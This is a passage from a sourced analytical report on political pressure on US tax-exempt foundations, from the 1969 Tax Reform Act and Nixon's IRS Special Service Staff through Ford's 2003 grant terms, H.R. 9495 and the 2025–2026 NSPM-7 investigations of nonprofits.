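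Its best example is the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation, which in the early 1970s began paying for lawsuits that led to the release of tens of thousands of mentally ill people from institutions. These contentious suits challenged how states treated their patients, so at least one foundation did take on state governments soon after the act.

The rest of the case relies heavily on what foundation presidents said. McGeorge Bundy wrote in his last annual report as Ford's president that the real danger in 1969 had been "timid trustees" who would misread the act and avoid controversy. He wrote that this happened less than many people feared, and that at Ford it did not happen "at all". A president has little reason to tell the public that politicians frightened his board. The center also has a reason to play down the retreat, since it wants readers to see large foundations as powerful and unaccountable.

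Alan Pifer, who had led the Carnegie Corporation in 1969, said in an oral history interview completed in 1998 that the Tax Reform Act of 1969 had caused "a wave of caution, conservatism in foundations". He thought this was real "for a while" but no longer saw any effect. Pifer had opposed parts of the law and blamed Bundy's arrogance for bringing it about, so he had no obvious motive to minimize the damage. His recollection suggests that Katz was right about the early years and the Capital Research Center was right about later years.

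### Falling share prices

Foundations also became poorer in the 1970s, as share prices fell sharply between 1972 and 1974. Hartke's subcommittee held two more days of hearings in November 1974, published in the Senate Finance Committee's *Impact of Current Economic Crisis on Foundations and Recipients of Foundation Money* (1974).

Foundation giving to Harvard can be used to roughly separate the effects of the market from those of politics, because grants to Harvard seldom worried Congress. *Foundation Gifts Fell in 1974-75 By $6.6 Million* (Cramer, 1975) reported that many foundations had drastically cut their gifts to the university that year because of weak share prices. *Ford's Troubles Are Harvard's, Too* (Cramer, 1975) described heavy market losses at Ford, one of Harvard's biggest benefactors. A civil rights group that lost foundation money in the same year may therefore have lost it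 because of the market rather than politics.

A foundation with less money might still cut its riskiest grants first. To detect that, a researcher would need to know what share of the budget went to contested work each year, because dollar totals alone would not separate cuts made out of fear from cuts caused by stock market losses.

### Ford before and after the act

Ford is a good test of the intimidation theory because Congress had criticized it more than any other foundation. If fear of Congress drove grantmaking in the 1970s, Ford should have retreated furthest.

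The largest change in Ford's civil rights funding was an increase, and it came before the 1969 act. Under Henry Heald, Ford's president until 1966, staff understood that race was a taboo subject. Soon after Bundy replaced him, Bundy announced that full equality for Black Americans was the country's most urgent domestic concern. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 to 40 percent of Ford's domestic program spending between 1965 and 1970. Edley and other staff had been pressing for more such grants, but the change of president clearly mattered a great deal.

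The 40 percent figure is for the first year under the new law. It rules out an immediate collapse, though Ford had presumably promised some of that money before the act passed.

Ford funded civil rights litigation both before and after 1969. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Race-rights Lawsuits* dates Ford's first major grant to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, of $1 million, to 1967. Ford gave the fund another $1.15 million in general support in 1969. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ethnic Rights Lawsuits*, Ford backed the new Puerto Rican Legal Defense and Education Fund in 1972 and spent $18 million on civil rights litigation groups from 1967 to 1975.

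That is an average of $2 million a year, less than 1 percent of a budget of roughly $250 million in the early 1970s. The total does not show whether the annual amount rose or fell after 1969. But more than two years after the act, Ford was helping to start a group that would sue over minority rights, which a frightened foundation would have been very unlikely to do.

Ford also paid for public-interest law firms, which represented people and causes that could not otherwise afford a lawyer. *Public Interest Law* (Jaffe, 1976) describes this work, which included cases on poverty and civil rights. The 1969 lobbying rules do not cover lawsuits, so Ford could pursue social change through litigation with little risk of a penalty tax. The rules may therefore have encouraged Ford to put more of its money into litigation, though it had begun funding civil rights cases two years earlier.

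Some of Ford's work did end or shrink. The act banned grants like the one Ford had made for voter registration in Cleveland, so Ford was complying with the law when it gave them up. Ford's retreat from community control of schools began before the House hearings. After the New York teachers' strikes, Bundy wrote in the 1968 annual report that the foundation had "no doctrinaire commitment to any particular solution", as the Philanthropy Roundtable recounts. The experiment had gone badly enough to explain his change of tone without pressure from Congress.

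Ford's total spending is an especially poor measure of its willingness to fund controversial work. Time reported that Bundy, in his first annual report, announced he would cut grants from $362 million a year to about $200 million because Ford had been spending beyond its means. Someone comparing Ford's grants in 1966 and 1971 without knowing this could mistake a budget cut for a political retreat.

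Ford did pass some caution on to its grantees. Its staff discussed the new limits with them and wrote the relevant parts of the act into grant letters. This was ordinary legal care, though a small organization might have found such a letter alarming.

Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in December 1976. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ford Foundation*, he complained about its large staff, its attachment to old programs and what he saw as anti-capitalist undertones in its work. The last complaint suggests that seven years under the 1969 law had not made the foundation cautious, though he was not a neutral judge.

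### How much retreat, in what, and for how long

The clearest decline was in grants that required extra procedures. Wadsworth reported that foundations had "sharply reduced grants to other than public charities", and Dressner described cuts in awards to individuals. Much of this decline came from the burden of complying with the law, which affected uncontroversial work too. The Council on Foundations proposed exempting grants below $5,000 from expenditure responsibility, which suggests that the burden was heaviest on small grants.

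Fear probably added to these cuts, though the penalties the IRS imposed gave foundations little reason for it. From 1970 through January 1974, the IRS assessed foundations $469,000 in penalty taxes under the new rules. Only $9,000 of that was apparently for taxable expenditures, the category that covers forbidden lobbying and election work, at a time when foundations gave away about $2 billion a year. The low figure could mean that foundations were obeying the limits or that they were staying too far inside them.

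Wadsworth suspected that some of the caution came from people who already disliked the work. He wrote that the law was less restrictive than some people's readings of it, and that the strict readings came mainly from opponents of "innovative effort". A trustee who had never liked a program could now use the law as an excuse, telling the staff that the tax code forbade it. To outsiders, this would look exactly like a chilling effect.

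The retreat therefore seems to have been real but limited. It was probably strongest at foundations without legal staff and from 1970 to about 1973, when the rules were new and the lobbying regulations were unfinished or unfamiliar. Ford kept funding civil rights and public-interest law, and Clark took up new lawsuits. The evidence is thinnest for small foundations and local protest groups, which did not leave archives like Ford's. Holman's complaint about cowardice may have been most accurate in those cases.

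## From Nixon's IRS to the 2024 nonprofit bill

The 1969 act applied to every private foundation. While Congress was writing it, the IRS began collecting files on particular people and organizations because of their politics, and kept the work secret from most of its staff.

### The Special Service Staff

In June 1969 the IRS came under pressure from both the White House and the Senate. On June 16 Arthur Burns, an adviser to President Nixon, told the IRS commissioner that the president was worried about tax-exempt money reaching groups that stirred up riots. On June 25 a Senate investigations subcommittee berated a senior IRS official, Leon Green, for doing too little about activist organizations, and Green recommended a special unit the same day. This account comes from *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into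 the intelligence agencies. The committee found no evidence that the White House ordered the unit, but some IRS staff felt they had made the White House a commitment.

The unit became known as the Special Service Staff. It eventually had files on about 8,000 people and 3,000 organizations, and many of the names came from FBI and Justice Department lists. At a 1975 hearing, published in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), Senator Frank Church read out some of the names, including the Ford Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP, about 50 branches of the National Urban League, and the Conservative Book Club.

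The staff could not open audits itself, so after checking the tax records for about 5,000 names, it referred 225 cases to field offices. The offices usually acted on these referrals, even when local agents saw little tax reason to. When the Detroit office declined one case, the head of the staff complained that enforcement could have "some salutary effect in this overall battle" against people he considered subversive. By June 1975, the project had produced $622,000 in tax assessments, $501,000 of it from four cases.

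Four years of tax enforcement produced little, but the White House had other aims. Time's *More Evidence* quoted a 1970 memo in which the Nixon aide Tom Huston wrote that the IRS could do "by administrative action" what the government could not do to some of these groups in court.

The list was secret, so it explains little of the caution that foundations showed in the early 1970s. The Ford Foundation was on it and kept funding civil rights. A new commissioner, Donald Alexander, abolished the unit in 1973, three days after Time described its files, according to Time's *Stealth and Taxes*. From then on, a foundation that suspected a political motive behind an audit could point to a documented precedent.

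Nixon's aides had a precedent from the Kennedy administration. In November 1961, President Kennedy told reporters he was sure the IRS looked into the financing of right-wing groups. The next day an IRS official asked for a list of groups to examine, and a colleague compiled one partly from Time and Newsweek. The IRS later added left-wing groups, partly to avoid charges of bias, but 19 of the 24 organizations on an expanded list in 1963 were right-wing. Seven organizations lost their tax exemptions in 1966 and 1967, six of them right-wing. The Church Committee considered the political selection of targets an abuse in itself but found no other abuse in the project.

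### The ban on requesting audits

Congress responded slowly. In 1976 it restricted other agencies' access to tax returns, which the FBI and CIA had been able to obtain almost at will. In 1998 it added section 7217 to the tax code, which makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staffs and most of the cabinet to ask the IRS, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit or other investigation of a particular taxpayer. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, stresses that the law explicitly names the president.

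An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison, as members of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) reminded the Treasury in a letter about reported plans to target left-leaning groups.

The ban has several gaps. It protects only particular taxpayers, so a president may still urge the IRS to look harder at a whole class of organizations. Kennedy made such a request in July 1963, when he phoned the commissioner to ask for an aggressive program on both sides of the political center. The treasury secretary may make some requests that follow from a change in tax policy. Members of Congress may ask the IRS to audit specific taxpayers, and often do. The law also depends on IRS employees' willingness to report their superiors.

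### What *Bob Jones* decided

Section 7217 limits who may ask for an investigation, while the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983) concerns the grounds on which the IRS may withdraw an exemption. Bob Jones University, a Christian university in South Carolina, banned interracial dating and marriage among its students. Goldsboro Christian Schools, which brought a companion case, admitted almost only white children. Both said their religion required these policies. They argued that the tax code exempts religious and educational organizations, and that they qualified as either without having to meet any other requirement.

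The Court ruled against them by eight votes to one. It held that Congress had written the exemption with charity law in mind, under which a charity must serve a public purpose and not act "contrary to established public policy". Racial discrimination in education clearly failed this test. But the Court added that the government should declare an institution not charitable "only where there can be no doubt" that its activity violates a fundamental public policy.

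Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but worried that the majority's reasoning would push charities to conform to the government's views. Justice William Rehnquist dissented because he thought Congress could have denied these exemptions but had not. The case also showed how much the official view of public policy can depend on who is president. In 1982 the Reagan administration told the Court that it intended to recognize both schools as tax-exempt, and it stopped defending the IRS's authority to deny the exemptions.

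People who want to revoke exemptions rely on the first part of the ruling, which lets the IRS look beyond the tax code's list of exempt purposes. Jason Smith, the Missouri Republican who chaired the House Ways and Means Committee, used the phrase "contrary to established public policy" in a 2024 letter asking the IRS to revoke a charity's exemption. Opponents rely on the ruling's limit. The senators who wrote to the Treasury in 2026 cited the case to show that unlawful conduct can endanger an exemption, and argued that disfavored views cannot.

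The opponents have the better reading. Congress, the courts and several presidents had all condemned racial discrimination in schools by 1983, and few disputed causes could meet a "no doubt" standard. But nobody knows exactly where the doctrine ends. Dale (2018), in *Revisiting Bob Jones University*, was still seeking clarity about "fundamental public policy" 35 years later, and Schmalbeck (2024) noted scholars' doubts about single-sex schools. A foundation with an unpopular program would probably win in court, but the case might take years.

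Bob Jones University survived the loss of its tax exemption. It dropped the dating ban in 2000 and regained the exemption in 2017, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Tax-Exemption and Public Policy*, more than 40 years after the IRS revoked it.

### How Ford came to rewrite its grant agreements

In 2003 members of Congress got the Ford Foundation to change its terms for thousands of grantees without passing a law or holding a hearing. The Nation's *Target Ford* gives the fullest account. That October the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, published a series about Ford's grants to Palestinian groups that critics accused of antisemitic conduct at a 2001 United Nations conference on racism in Durban, South Africa. One of the groups, LAW, had received $1.1 million from Ford since 1997, and another, the Palestinian NGO Network, had received more than $1.4 million. Ford first replied that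 it had seen no sign of antisemitic conduct by its grantees.

Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat and a strong supporter of Israel, and 19 other members of Congress wrote to Ford to demand an investigation. The American Jewish Congress urged lawmakers to examine the tax-exempt status of foundations like Ford. On November 13 Senator Rick Santorum, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked for a formal inquiry. Four days later Ford's president, Susan Berresford, told Nadler that Ford would stop funding LAW, have accountants help decide which grantees to audit, and change its standard grant letter.

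The new letter went to about 5,000 grantees in January 2004. Each had to agree not to "promote or engage in violence, terrorism, bigotry or the destruction of any state", and not to pass money to any group that did. The promise covered all of a grantee's funds, including money from other donors. A university could in theory lose its Ford grants for showing a film that somebody considered bigoted, even if Ford had not paid for the screening.

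The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Universities Protest Rules Imposed by 2 Foundations* (2004) reported that nine leading universities had protested to the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations about the antiterrorism terms both had added. Ford answered with a side letter saying its clause applied only to a university's official speech and conduct. Harvard accepted this in the summer, but Stanford held out until late 2004. Stanford's provost told his faculty that Ford would not explain what "official speech" meant.

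The Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns to change drug laws, asked Ford to add a sentence saying the ban covered conduct and not advocacy. The two could not agree, and the alliance returned a $200,000 grant.

The ACLU's refusal was more awkward because its director, Anthony Romero, a former Ford executive, had privately advised the foundation to copy language from existing federal law, and the ACLU had at first signed the pledge. In October 2004, after board members objected, the ACLU turned down a combined $1.15 million in future funding from Ford and Rockefeller. In *ACLU Declines Ford and Rockefeller Grants Due to Restrictive Funding Agreement*, Romero wrote that the two foundations felt they were working in "a climate of fear and intimidation". He objected especially to undefined words such as "bigotry". Ford had given the ACLU's foundation $17 million since 1999, so the decision put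 an important source of money at risk.

Ford replied that a private foundation may choose what it supports. It also claimed the right to fund civil liberties groups that defend the legal rights of bigots, in *Assessing New Anti-Terrorism Policies* (Grantmakers in the Arts). The Anti-Defamation League, which had criticized Ford in 2003, supported the new terms and argued in *Protecting Civil Rights and American Values* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy) that Ford was not silencing such views by declining to pay for them. The ACLU answered in *Promoting Democratic Freedoms* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy) that the terms could chill democratic debate.

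The league was right about the law, since the First Amendment restrains only the government. But Ford did not write the terms alone. Nadler told The Nation they came from "a back-and-forth negotiation" between his office, Ford and some Jewish groups. He denied coercing anyone, and Berresford said nobody had forced the wording on Ford.

Ford's decision to end LAW's grants is weak evidence of a chilling effect, because an audit commissioned by LAW's donors had reportedly found that it mismanaged several million dollars. The new grant letter is much stronger evidence, because Ford was not legally required to adopt it and it went well beyond a ban on supporting terrorism. Ford also announced it within five weeks of the first article, while senators were calling for an investigation.

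People close to Berresford said she had 1969 in mind. She joined Ford in 1970, and in 2003 foundations were already fighting a bill that would have stopped them from counting administrative costs toward the 5 percent payout. She may also have sincerely disliked what happened at Durban, but it is hard to believe Ford would have chosen this wording without the pressure.

The concession achieved its immediate purpose, as the senators never held their hearings. Nadler claimed credit for having "cut the ground out from under them". Ford also began funding some of its critics, including the Anti-Defamation League, which received $361,000 in 2004, its first Ford grant since 1967. When The Nation's article appeared in 2006, it was too early to tell how far Ford's other grantmaking had changed, and the extent is still unknown.

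In February 2005 the Justice Department cited the new terms in court while defending a rule against an ACLU lawsuit. The rule required charities to check their staff and grantees against terrorism watch lists. Rockefeller softened its terms for 2006, but Berresford said she had no plans to change Ford's.

### The Tea Party applications

Conservative groups soon had their own reason to distrust the IRS. In May 2013 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that IRS staff had searched applications for tax exemption for names such as "Tea Party" and "Patriots", then held those groups' applications for extra review of their political activity. Many of the applicants wanted 501(c)(4) status. Of the 298 delayed applications the inspector general examined, 96 had such names. Some groups waited more than three years, and the IRS asked some for lists of their donors. By December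 2012 the IRS had denied none of the applications, but 28 applicants had withdrawn. Some may have withdrawn out of fear, and others because they were tired of waiting.

The Senate Finance Committee then carried out a two-year bipartisan investigation. Both parties agreed in 2015 that the IRS had mismanaged the applications, but only Republicans saw political bias. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation the same year without bringing charges. In 2017 the inspector general reported that the IRS had also selected applications using terms associated with the left, including "Progressive" and "Occupy". That finding undermines the claim that the IRS singled out only conservatives, but it does not prove that the IRS treated both sides equally. The IRS apologized to conservative groups that year as part of a court settlement.

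None of these inquiries proved that the White House had ordered the delays, so section 7217 offered the applicants little protection. The rules on how much political work a 501(c)(4) organization may do were vague, and IRS staff used applicants' names as a shortcut for applying them. An applicant whose file sat untouched for three years would have had trouble telling that shortcut from a deliberate attack.

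### H.R. 9495

The exemption of a formally designated terrorist organization is suspended automatically under existing law. In 2024 the House considered extending this to "terrorist supporting organizations". H.R. 9495 combined the idea with a popular measure to spare Americans held hostage abroad from penalties for late taxes. The bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Stop Terror-Financing and Tax Penalties on American Hostages Act* (2024), set out this procedure:

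1. The treasury secretary would notify an organization that it had given more than a minimal amount of "material support or resources" to a terrorist group within the past three years. The notice would describe the support, but could leave out details for reasons of national security or law enforcement.
2. The organization would have 90 days to satisfy the secretary that it had not given the support. Alternatively, it could make reasonable efforts to get the support back and certify that it would give no more. It could use this second option only once in five years.
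3. If it did neither, the secretary would designate it and its exemption would stop at once.
4. It could then appeal within the IRS or go to a federal district court, where the government could show the judge classified evidence that the organization would not see.

The definition could also cover a charity's funders. Once the Treasury had designated a charity as a supporter of terrorism, giving money to that charity would count as support too. The bill did not expressly require that the funder know what its grantee was doing.

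An earlier bill with the same language on exemptions, H.R. 6408, had passed the House 382 to 11 in April 2024. By the time H.R. 9495 reached the floor, Donald Trump had won the presidential election. On November 12 the House voted 256 to 145 for it, short of the two-thirds required under a fast-track procedure. Nine days later the bill needed only a simple majority and passed 219 to 184. The NonProfit Times' *Bill To Pull Exempt Status Passes In The House* reported that 15 Democrats voted for the bill and one Republican, Thomas Massie of Kentucky, voted against it. Nadler voted against it both times.

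Smith argued that taxpayers should not subsidize groups that fund terrorism. His best example was the Alliance for Global Justice, an Arizona charity that sponsored Samidoun, a network supporting Palestinian prisoners. Biden's Treasury Department had designated Samidoun a sham charity that raised money for terrorists, but the Alliance was still tax-exempt. Claudia Tenney, a New York Republican, pointed out that under existing law a group automatically lost its exemption only if the government designated the group itself.

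Lloyd Doggett, a Texas Democrat who led the opposition, replied that supporting terrorism was already a crime. He feared that a president could use the bill against hospitals, universities and news organizations, and thought the threat alone would do "great damage to American civil society". He also examined nine letters Smith had sent the IRS in September seeking action against charities, and said that in one of them Smith treated a group's protests and civil disobedience as support for terrorism. The ACLU (2024) objected that the treasury secretary could effectively shut down a charity based on an accusation.

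Both sides overstated their case. In the first debate (Congressional Record, 2024), Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that targeted groups would have no appeal and no way to correct a mistake, but the bill provided both. Smith said the bill answered every concern about due process, although an organization would lose its exemption before any judge reviewed the case and might never see the evidence. In an ordinary revocation, an organization keeps its exemption during the IRS's internal appeal. Smith had complained to the IRS about its "historically slow pace", and the bill would have sped up the process by removing that protection.

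Republicans accused Democrats of changing their votes only because Trump had won. Doggett admitted that he had voted for the same language before and that the election had changed his view of the risk, though he had also asked in committee for stronger safeguards. The Senate received the bill on December 2, the last action Congress Docket (2024) lists. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

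## Threats to tax-exempt status in 2025 and 2026

When Trump returned to the White House, his Treasury lacked the new power that H.R. 9495 would have given it. Over the next two years his administration pressed nonprofits mainly through existing executive powers, while Republican chairmen in the House ran their own inquiries. Officials' public threats went well beyond their written orders, and both went beyond anything agencies have visibly done to a large foundation.

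### Harvard and the foundation tax

Harvard was the first prominent target. Trump called for it to lose its exemption on April 15, 2025, and again on May 2 (Kuttner, 2026, *Trump Weaponizes the IRS Against Liberal Nonprofits*). He wrote in a post that spring that Harvard should perhaps "be Taxed as a Political Entity". Members of the Senate Finance Committee quoted the post in their September 2026 letter to the Treasury, adding that he objected to Harvard's diversity programs and its handling of antisemitism. None of these statements was a formal order, and section 7217 forbids a president from asking the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer. But an IRS employee who read the posts could hardly have doubted what the president wanted. The IRS has announced no revocation.

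The House meanwhile tried to raise the tax on foundations' investment income. Its budget bill, which passed on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, would have kept the 1.39 percent rate for foundations with less than $50 million in assets. The rate would have risen to 2.78 percent for those with at least $50 million, 5 percent for those with at least $250 million, and 10 percent for those with at least $5 billion. A foundation with $10 billion that earned 7 percent would have owed $70 million a year instead of about $9.7 million. The extra $60 million equals about 12 percent of its required annual payout.

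The proposed rates depended only on size, so they would have applied equally to the Lilly Endowment, which gives heavily to religious causes, and to liberal foundations of similar size. The Senate left the increase out, and the law Trump signed on July 4 kept the old rate. Congress did raise the tax on the richest universities' investment income, to as much as 8 percent. It also tightened limits on executive pay at nonprofits, and the Treasury and IRS were preparing regulations on those limits in June 2026, according to Accounting Today's *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny*.

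### Soros, NSPM-7 and the attorney general's memo

The financier George Soros has given much of his fortune to the Open Society Foundations, a network now headed by his son Alex that supports human rights and liberal causes. In August 2025 Trump wrote that both men should be charged under RICO, the federal racketeering law. The following month, newspapers reported that a Justice Department official had pushed federal prosecutors to investigate the network, as the legal advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) noted in a court complaint. A year later, leaked plans to act against the network concerned taxes rather than racketeering.

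On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. On September 22, Trump issued an executive order designating "Antifa", a loose label for militant antifascists, as a domestic terrorist organization. On September 25, he issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which directed the FBI-led terrorism task forces to "investigate, prosecute, and disrupt" people and organizations engaged in political violence. Protect Democracy's *Demanding transparency on the administration's nonprofit "enemies" lists* (2025) objected that the memorandum also listed beliefs as signs of extremism, including hostility to "traditional American views on family, religion, and morality".

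The important part of NSPM-7 for foundations was its instruction to the IRS commissioner to make sure that no tax-exempt organization was "directly or indirectly" financing political violence or domestic terrorism. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Directs IRS to Police Tax-Exempts on Political Violence* (2025) reports that the commissioner was also to refer offending organizations, and their officers and employees, to the Justice Department "for investigation and possible prosecution".

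This was a real order, but it could not change the law on exemptions. Bloomberg Government's *Strong Policies Shield Tax-Exempts From 'Domestic Terror' Probes* points out that section 501(p) of the tax code, which automatically suspends the exemptions of supporters of terrorism, was meant for foreign terrorism. Calling a domestic movement terrorist therefore does not suspend anyone's exemption. The IRS would still have to use its slow ordinary procedure, and it had lost a quarter of its workforce earlier that year.

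In October the Wall Street Journal reported that a senior IRS official had drawn up a list of possible targets that included Soros and his organizations. Doggett and Sewell (2026), two Democrats on the Ways and Means Committee, cited the report when they asked the IRS who had made the list and whether anyone had acted on it.

On December 4, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memo instructing prosecutors and agents on how to carry out NSPM-7. CBS News' *FBI and IRS to investigate nonprofit groups for domestic terrorism links* reports that the memo told agencies to search their files for intelligence on antifa groups and send it to the FBI. The FBI was to compile a list of groups whose acts "may constitute domestic terrorism". LexBlog reprints the memo's wording on tax charges, which prosecutors were to consider where they suspected extremist groups of "defrauding the Internal Revenue Service".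 According to the senators' letter, the memo also ordered law enforcement to map these groups' financial sponsors.

Bondi's text describes people who use or threaten violence to advance certain agendas, including "extreme views in favor of mass migration and open borders" and "anti-capitalism". That is narrower than defining terrorism by opinion, which critics often say she did. But an investigator might think that a foundation that pays for immigration lawyers shares one of these agendas, even though it has no part in the violence. The words "indirectly" and "may" leave much to the investigator's judgment.

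### What the FBI, the IRS and prosecutors have done

CBS News reported in March 2026 that the FBI and IRS were setting up a joint "mission control command center" at the FBI to investigate nonprofits. Agents from IRS Criminal Investigation would join it for a year at a time. A spokesperson confirmed the partnership and told Fox News that the division was acting in accordance with NSPM-7.

The operation was small at first. In April, the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told senators that 15 of his employees were working on domestic terrorism at the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Moves Workers to DOJ for Domestic Terrorism Task Force* (2026). Even if all 15 were special agents, they were less than 1 percent of those in the IRS's criminal branch, which has more than 2,000 according to Protect Democracy's *Nonprofit primer*. *Here's How the IRS Is Taking on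 the Networks Potentially Funding Antifa* (O'Neil, 2026) reported that in late May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed "substantial progress" in tracing who funds antifa and promised to report more within weeks or months.

The fullest account of the results comes from an internal IRS memo that the New York Times obtained in November, which Walker (2026) summarizes in *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups*. The IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations of left-wing organizations. The memo did not name them, and whether any is a foundation is unknown. The IRS had also worked with the FBI on protests outside Delaney Hall, an immigration jail in Newark, New Jersey. It examined protesters' finances, including their Venmo payments, and then, as NSPM-7 had directed, looked at organizations that officials believed were paying for the demonstrations.

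Prosecutors' most severe public step was the indictment of the Southern Poverty Law Center, an Alabama civil rights group that tracks extremists. ICNL's *Congressional Investigations*, a list of inquiries into nonprofits, reports that a federal grand jury charged the center in spring 2026 with wire fraud, false statements to a bank and conspiracy to launder money. The charges concern a past program that paid informants inside extremist groups, and prosecutors allege that donors' money went to leaders of violent hate groups. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish* reports that critics call the case political. An indictment does not by itself end a tax exemption, but the center is a public charity that relies partly on donations, so the charges could hurt it long before a verdict.

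In December 2025, Protect Democracy asked the IRS for any directives, guidance or policies for carrying out the antifa order and NSPM-7, according to its complaint (Protect Democracy, 2026). The IRS replied on January 12 that it had searched and found nothing. Two months later, an IRS spokesperson cited NSPM-7 as the basis for the work with the FBI. The two statements seem inconsistent, but both could be true if managers gave their instructions orally or after the search.

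Protect Democracy sued the IRS on April 29, 2026. The suit seeks only records, so even a complete victory would not stop an investigation, though the New York Post later described it as accusing the administration of illegally using the tax code against opponents. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Protect Democracy Project v. Internal Revenue Service* shows no ruling on the merits by late September, only status reports every 60 days. A suit filed a week before this one seeks records of any White House attempt to steer the IRS toward opponents, according to American Oversight, which represents Protect Democracy in both. Another, from November 2025, seeks other agencies' lists of targeted nonprofits.

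### The Treasury's reported plan

On August 27, 2026, the New York Post reported in *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center* (Franey, 2026) that Bessent's aides were drafting a "blueprint" for revoking the tax exemptions of left-wing nonprofits. Three unnamed sources mentioned the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group. Kuttner lists other reported targets, including the Service Employees International Union and MediaJustice. According to the passage that the senators quote, officials wanted "a good chunk of the crackdown" done before the November elections.

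The Post estimated what the three organizations would have owed for 2024 at the 21 percent corporate rate. The Soros network would have owed $163.6 million of the roughly $165 million total, CAIR's chapters about $860,000 together, and the Southern Poverty Law Center about $354,000. The Soros figure implies taxable income of nearly $780 million. For the other two, the loss of their donors' tax deductions would probably matter far more than the tax bill.

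Bisignano's earlier assurances to Congress are hard to reconcile with this report. He told the Ways and Means Committee that he was committed "100 percent" to an IRS that would not open audits or revoke exemptions for political reasons. He told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency had "never" acted on Trump's statements about his opponents and that those statements had "no influence".

His testimony could still be literally accurate, since he was speaking about the president's remarks, whereas NSPM-7 is a written order and the reported blueprint came from the Treasury. Doggett and Sewell (2026) quote an official in the Post who complained that some people were "moving too slowly at the IRS". That might refer to civil servants resisting political pressure or only to the usual pace of an audit, but either way it suggests that officials above the IRS wanted particular results. The story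 relies on anonymous sources, though, and people in the administration may have leaked it partly to frighten the organizations it named.

Doggett and Sewell sent the IRS sixteen questions in April, and by September 1 the agency had answered none of them. On September 2, Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Raphael Warnock of Georgia asked Bessent to provide the blueprint, the names of the people who wrote it and the legal standard for "indirectly" financing violence by September 15. They also asked whether Bessent should take part at all, since he had spent years at Soros's investment firm, including as chief investment officer.

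As far as the public record shows, no large foundation has lost its tax exemption since the start of 2025. The IRS may still be auditing foundations, because a confidential audit that began in the summer of 2026 could continue for a long time without becoming public.

### The Ways and Means Committee and foreign money

The House Ways and Means Committee has worked more openly. Its chairman, Jason Smith, focused on Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and whom Smith accuses of ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Singham is connected to the media outlet BreakThrough News, the research institute Tricontinental, and The People's Forum, an activist group in Manhattan. The committee first asked them for records in 2025. In June 2026, Smith welcomed reports that a grand jury was issuing subpoenas in a Justice Department investigation of Singham (House Ways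 and Means Committee, *Chairman Smith*, 2026).

In July the committee subpoenaed all three groups. The House Ways and Means Committee's *ICYMI* (2026) lists what they must produce, including communications with Singham, contracts with foreign entities and records on foreign donors who gave more than $5,000, whether directly or through a donor-advised fund. The People's Forum must also identify the groups it funds abroad. Common Dreams reported that BreakThrough News called its subpoena a "flagrant abuse of power" and said it takes no money from foreign governments or institutions. In August BreakThrough News and The People's Forum were contesting the subpoenas and comparing them to McCarthyism, according to Modern Action's *Nonprofits linked to Singham challenge House subpoenas* (2026).

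That same week in July, the committee approved three bills on the tax-exempt sector. *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills* (Cohn, 2026) reported that they include new disclosure requirements for foreign funding. The bills will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first. CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money* noted that the Republican push could also force more disclosure from Freedom 250, a group linked to Trump that staged the country's 250th birthday celebrations with tens of millions of dollars from sources it does not have to name.

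Smith has also asked the IRS to act against particular groups, which members of Congress are allowed to do. In a January letter, Smith (2026) questioned the tax exemption of CAIR's California chapter, citing Texas's designation of CAIR as a terrorist organization. In September the committee urged the IRS to revoke the exemption of the Middle East Children's Alliance over alleged ties to a Palestinian terrorist group, according to *House Republicans press IRS to strip Middle East Children's Alliance* (Mizell, 2026). In a letter obtained by Fox News, Smith and every other Republican on the committee also asked Bessent for more audits and revocations.

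Most of these targets were grantees or operating charities. But on May 14 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4) organization that funds liberal advocacy. At a Ways and Means hearing in February, a witness attacked the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss for influencing American policy through his foundations, as Nomani reported.

### The administration's case and the legal objections

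The administration's case starts from a sound rule that a charity may not have a substantial illegal purpose. In 1975 the IRS ruled that an antiwar group did not qualify for exemption because it mainly sponsored protests at which it urged people to break local laws. Wyden and Warnock cite that ruling themselves. A nonprofit that organized violence or knowingly paid for it could properly lose its exemption. Some of the violence is real. In March 2026 a jury in northern Texas convicted nine people whom prosecutors described as an antifa cell, for crimes that included the attempted murder of a police officer at an immigration detention center.

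The link to large funders is weak. The Texas convictions concerned people who carried out or supported that attack, and neither the convictions nor the leaked IRS memo has publicly tied a large foundation to violence. Foundations commonly give general support to organizations whose members join many protests. If one member breaks a window, the foundation could in principle be accused of "indirectly" financing violence, and NSPM-7 sets no test of what the foundation must have known. A court would very likely require such a test before upholding a revocation.

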